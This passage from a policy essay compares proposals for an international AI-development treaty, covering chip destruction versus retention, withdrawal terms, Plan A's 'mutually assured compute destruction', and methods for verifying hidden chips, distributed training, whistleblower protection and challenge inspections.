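The alternative is to destroy the chips. Scher and colleagues compare the two policies by breakout time, the time a state would need to build a prohibited system after deciding to break or leave the treaty. If governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more, giving other states plenty of time to respond.

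If the chips were still in place, a state could carry out a prohibited training run very quickly. At the speed assumed in the treaty's calculations, the 500,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's Project Rainier could complete a training run as large as the biggest of 2025 in 12 days. The treaty's dispute procedure gives a state accused of a violation five days to explain itself. A bandwidth cap would delay the run, because the state would have to rebuild its fast network before starting.

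Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips. They believe strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough, and that the benefits of existing AI are worth preserving. The inference problem weakens this case, since chips that operators have to switch off provide no benefit but still shorten breakout time. Banning new production would be a middle course, which the draft mentions as an option if tracking fails. Existing chips would keep working, and breakout time would lengthen as they wore out.

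### Leaving the treaty

Article XV allows a state to withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must remove all covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory and place them under control that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. The United States would have to give up most of the world's AI chips to leave. Scher and colleagues did not readily find another treaty with such demanding exit terms.

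A government that wanted to leave badly enough might simply refuse. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues therefore mention three ways to make withdrawal harder, though they include none of them in Article XV:

- Each side could install off-switches in the other's clusters.
- New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences.
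- States could put important data centers in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them.

An off-switch requires both governments to trust the same device. The owner must trust that the rival will not use the switch without cause, and the rival must trust that the owner has not secretly disabled it. Cankaya's design avoids the need for this shared trust in a chip.

If a state refuses to give up its chips and there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence, Article XII allows others to take "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes, normally as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. Consolidated chips would be easy targets. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as examples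 of such actions.

Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. The United States or China seems very unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own soil. The Executive Council is supposed to review each attack afterwards, but either founding member could apparently block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection.

### Plan A and mutual compute destruction

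The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, relies much more heavily on the threat of destruction. In Plan A, its recommended path, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centers, where each can send auditors to check on the other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips and to have the monitoring technology ready in one to two years.

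The biggest difference from the MIRI draft is that Plan A lets the stock of chips keep growing while it pauses progress in software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* agrees that this has a safety benefit, because with more hardware, developers can get better results from large models that reason in readable text and don't need to switch to designs that are harder to oversee. But the extra chips would also make it more dangerous if the deal collapsed.

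Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would build its data centers in Canada, and its chips would depend on messages from the United States. If either country caught the other cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centers.

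Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. In Plan A, computing power increases about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year without this growth could take about two weeks in 2033 (5^2 = 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (5^4 = 625 times faster). Even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long. A cheat could also use every banned algorithm at once, because companies would have to publish their discoveries.

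Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centers. China might leave American data centers alone to save its own, just as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. Punishing an American violation would put China further behind. Under Plan A, it would have about half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except the chips in protected storage. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, or the violator could quickly rebuild.

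Other critics focus on the politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states with their own interests. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for detailing how governments would monitor and destroy computing power while it barely covers how they would make decisions together.

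Forethought leans towards the opposite order, which is to stop building chips and factories first and let software improve slowly. Governments could add hardware later if that turned out to be safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy hardware they already had. The drawback is that new software can leak to secret projects.

The MIRI draft restricts software research as well as training, so anyone who cheats should have fewer new algorithms to exploit. But its cap on chip production is optional. If the Executive Council never imposed one and computing capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, the stock would be 100 times larger within five years, leaving as much capacity open to misuse as Plan A would have accumulated by 2033.

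## Detecting chips that a state has hidden

Checks on declared data centers miss any chips that a government leaves off its register. Under the MIRI draft, each state searches its own territory, so a cheating government would control the police and auditors looking for its chips. Even a thousand H100s, about 0.005% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, could finish a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

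Scher and colleagues propose sending foreign inspectors to accompany the domestic search, but they accept that a state could deliberately undermine the search. They also want intelligence agencies to locate rivals' chips before the treaty takes effect. After that, the United States and China would each need evidence that doesn't depend on the other's honesty.

### Ten ways to check on another country

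*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to detect two kinds of violation when the state responsible is trying to hide them: a data center that breaks agreed limits, for example on its size or location, and a training run that exceeds a FLOP limit or lacks a licence. The survey draws on earlier work on AI governance and arms control, and on informal conversations with experts.

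The ten methods fall into three groups according to the cooperation they need. A state can use the first five, called national technical means, without the suspect's permission. The next three are inspections, which need the suspect's consent. The last two need an agreement on how companies design AI chips.

| Method | What it could reveal | Precedent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Satellite images that help plan nuclear inspections | Sites built to escape notice from above |
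| Whistleblowers | Inside knowledge of a secret project | US rewards for reporting securities fraud | Projects with few, loyal staff |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained electricity use | Economists' checks on China's growth figures | Sites that resemble other heavy users |
| Customs data | Unexplained chip imports | US checks on exported weapons | Chips from domestic factories |
| Financial intelligence | Large or odd purchases | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions | Purchases with a plausible innocent use |
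| Data center inspections | Chips missing from the inventory, or extra ones | 18 inspections a year under the New START nuclear treaty | Violations that the host conceals before the visit |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a plant can make | Chemical weapons inspections | Undeclared plants |
| AI developer inspections | Unapproved code, worried staff | Nuclear inspections | Software, which is quick to hide or change |
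| Chip location tracking | Chips away from their declared site | Tracking of nuclear material and medicines | Older chips without the feature |
| Chip-based reporting | Banned uses | Nvidia cards that detected cryptocurrency mining | Older chips without the feature |

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's missiles, which is much like counting chips in a declared building. Energy monitoring has a much weaker precedent. Economists compared China's reported growth with its electricity use and suspected that the growth figures were too high, but they weren't trying to find a single building. Wasil and colleagues call energy monitoring plausible in theory but unproven in practice, and they think rough measurements might catch only large violations.

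They expect each method to make up for gaps in the others. For example, unusual electricity use could point to a building that satellite analysts had overlooked, and an informant could tell inspectors what to look for inside. This works less well when several methods fail for the same reason. A state that makes its own chips and pays for them from a secret budget would leave few traces in customs or bank records. American analysts may therefore find both kinds of records less useful as China's chip industry grows.

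The survey lists ideas to develop. Wasil and colleagues say their search was not systematic or comprehensive, and they did not measure how often any method would catch a violation. They also left out detection of banned inference, which has become more urgent since 2024.

### Following chips instead of hunting for buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification approaches they reviewed needed years of research. But they argued that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. For example, a chip might eventually prove its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, if engineers can protect the secret key that identifies it. Until then, inspectors can visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. These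 inspections could start immediately if governments gave their rivals access.

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips from a known starting point to relying on finding secret data centers. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and better methods of distributed training could let many sites train a model together. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, so auditors can compare how many chips factories made with how many states declared. A hidden stockpile would appear as a gap between the two numbers, even if nobody knew where it was.

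*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) roughly estimates that gap. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The true figure is probably far lower, since reaching the limit would require one government to own all the missing chips and run them together. A million H100s would draw 700 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a site that size would be very hard to hide.

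The estimate is a limit on size and does not include a probability of detection. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal but does not rule it out. It is hard to judge from public information how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods. The AI Futures Project expects that governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, but this does not establish how small a site they could find. Even if the expectation is right, the other 1.5% of the 2025 stock would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the danger would depend on whether thousands of small firms or one government held them.

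### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, asked how verification methods could back each other up. They interviewed 18 experts and adapted a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear safeguards. It divides verification into four tasks:

1. Confirm that declared AI work is what the operator says it is.
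2. Confirm that this work follows the rules.
3. Confirm that known clusters are not doing other, undeclared work.
4. Confirm that there are no hidden clusters.

A state that cheats will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so good monitoring of declared sites cannot make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each of which would cover all four tasks. The three technical layers are security features on the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people and consist of whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. For hidden clusters, the technical layers would need either tamper-proof hardware that won't run without proof of compliance, or a record of who has held each chip since it left the factory. Existing chips are a problem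 for both approaches. If a treaty came into force soon, the search for hidden clusters would therefore depend mostly on the three human layers. These need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear.

Baker and colleagues list satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements rather than layers of this scheme, because a determined state could defeat them even if the inspectors did everything well. The effort to defeat them could still expose the project, since it would involve more contractors and workers, any of whom might talk.

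Frontier AI projects have needed many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. A secret project would probably need fewer now that AI writes most of the code at leading companies, although people still have to build and maintain the data center.

The six layers are also meant to detect larger violations than the smallest ones the MIRI draft bans. Baker and colleagues consider work that takes thousands of chips several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at the speed assumed in the treaty would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the Strict Threshold. A state could therefore break the treaty with a run too small for some of these layers to detect.

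### How small a site could a rival find?

Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Electricity use helps explain the range. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. Ten thousand draw seven megawatts, which requires substantial electrical equipment, while a hundred draw only as much as a hundred homes. To find the largest sites, Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every factory that uses a comparable amount of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that none has become a data center.

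Appendix D of the MIRI draft rates how well each method would help one state check on another. The ratings cover clusters of five sizes, from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Method | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | All five sizes | |
| Sales and supply records | All five sizes | |
| Whistleblowers | All five sizes | |
| Inspections | 100 and above | 16 |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 10,000 | |
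| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and above | 1,000 |
| Power monitoring | 10,000 and above | |
| Interviews and human intelligence | | All five sizes |
| Payments to owners | | All five sizes |
| Location-reporting firmware | | 16 and 100 |

Some of these judgements look generous. Mandatory reports are a good way to find honest owners, but a government that hides chips will also leave them out of its reports. The top rating is easier to justify for sales records, because even secret government projects have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. However, Scher and colleagues rate these records as less useful to a state searching its own territory for small clusters, and suggest that foreign inspectors might see only samples of them. Inspectors can confirm that a building holds 100 chips, but they first need a reason to go there.

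Whistleblowers rank higher here than in the domestic search, where Scher and colleagues would not rely on them. This makes sense because a government can investigate its own companies in many other ways, while a foreign rival may have no other source inside a secret facility.

### Training spread over many small sites

The first version of the MIRI draft's definition limited the computing speed that anyone could keep at an unregistered site but not the memory, so someone could have tried to train a large model on many small sites connected over the internet, each below the limit. The treaty already banned this, but inspectors who found one site might not have been able to prove that it was part of something larger.

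MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a computer simulation of how efficiently networks of many sites could train a model over the internet. The simulation extrapolated from published experiments to larger scales that nobody had tried, to predict how good the finished models would be.

In response, MIRI added the memory limit to the definition. With less memory allowed at each site, a secret project would have to use fewer chips per site. In the simulation, this nearly doubles the cost of training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

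A government might be willing to pay double. The extra sites are a bigger obstacle, because MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of them, with technicians visiting each one. If each site had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered, independently of the others, a project with 10,000 sites would have a 37% chance of keeping them all secret (0.9999^10,000). With 50,000 sites, the chance would be less than 1%.

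MIRI concludes that an evader is highly unlikely to keep such a project secret. This is convincing for a private group, but a government could choose its technicians and control the local police, so the chance of discovery at each site might be much lower. The simulation's numbers are also provisional, since they depend on extrapolation and MIRI had not published the full report when it announced them in April.

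### Protecting people who report violations

Article X of the MIRI draft would protect anyone who in good faith gives credible information about hidden chips or banned research, including employees, officials and suppliers. It would also cover relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of them. Employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them, and governments could not dismiss, prosecute or otherwise punish them. The Technical Body would accept anonymous reports, and member states would offer asylum and safe travel.

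Nuclear safeguards have no comparable protection for informants against their own governments. Scher and colleagues cite American laws as precedents for asylum, including a 1992 act that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. They think international refugee law might need an amendment to cover people who report AI violations.

The draft does not offer informants money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues report that three people who exposed the misuse of customers' cash at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Scher and colleagues say that states could add payments, but other governments might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

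Whistleblowers most need legal protection in a state that is hiding chips, but it is least reliable there because the government may also break the whistleblower rules. Asylum helps only people who can leave the country. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between foreign inspectors and staff, so that an informant does not have to make the first contact. However, inspectors could meet only the staff they know about, so people working at a secret site might never get a meeting.

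### Challenge inspections

If a state has credible information about a violation, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, the suspected state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the requesting state and the suspected state must have approved the inspectors, so the Technical Body keeps lists of acceptable people.

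No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit. Twenty visits might be enough to check a few suspected large sites, but they would cover very few of the sites in a network of 50,000 small ones. MIRI mentions random inspections as another way to find such networks, but Article X allows challenge inspections only where there is credible information.

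The process may also be too slow. If a state goes through the five-day dispute procedure first, the 24 hours allowed for access bring the delay to six days, which is long enough for 2,000 H100s to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. The Council's discussions would take more time, and the draft sets no deadline for them.

A bigger problem is that the United States and China can each veto inspections of themselves. Article X repeats the Council's consensus rule and makes no exception for a member under suspicion. Other countries have no veto unless they join the Council.

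Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite voting rule. Any member can request an inspection of any site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state can vote. If the two-member Council in the MIRI draft adopted this rule, nobody could vote on an American request to inspect a site in China, and the inspection would always go ahead. The two countries might find that hard to accept, although the limit of 20 a year would prevent the worst abuse. The majority vote in MIRI's September version was a compromise, since it gave no single country a veto.

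### When one side blocks an inspection

The MIRI draft relies on intelligence to make up for the veto. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and the Technical Body would have to give both everything it learns, unfiltered. Each side would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote monitoring, and not to hide things from them. If China blocked an inspection, American analysts could still compare China's register with chip sales, watch the site from above and look for informants.

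Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, or treat the refusal itself as a violation. The MIRI draft does neither when a Council member uses its veto. But a state with credible evidence could impose sanctions, or as a last resort take Protective Actions, without waiting for the Council.

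National intelligence has helped inspectors before. Member states gave the IAEA satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment work. The agency also demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about plutonium production there.

However, intelligence can't fully replace on-site inspections. It is weakest for small clusters and for activity inside military sites, where inspections would be most valuable. Governments also keep their sources secret, which makes it hard to convince others that a violation has occurred. An American president who was sure that China was cheating might be unable to show the evidence to countries whose support would matter for sanctions.

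Those countries would have less information of their own, because the draft guarantees the Technical Body's full data only to the United States and China. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weaker intelligence services could trust the United States and China to check on each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. That would stop working if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations.
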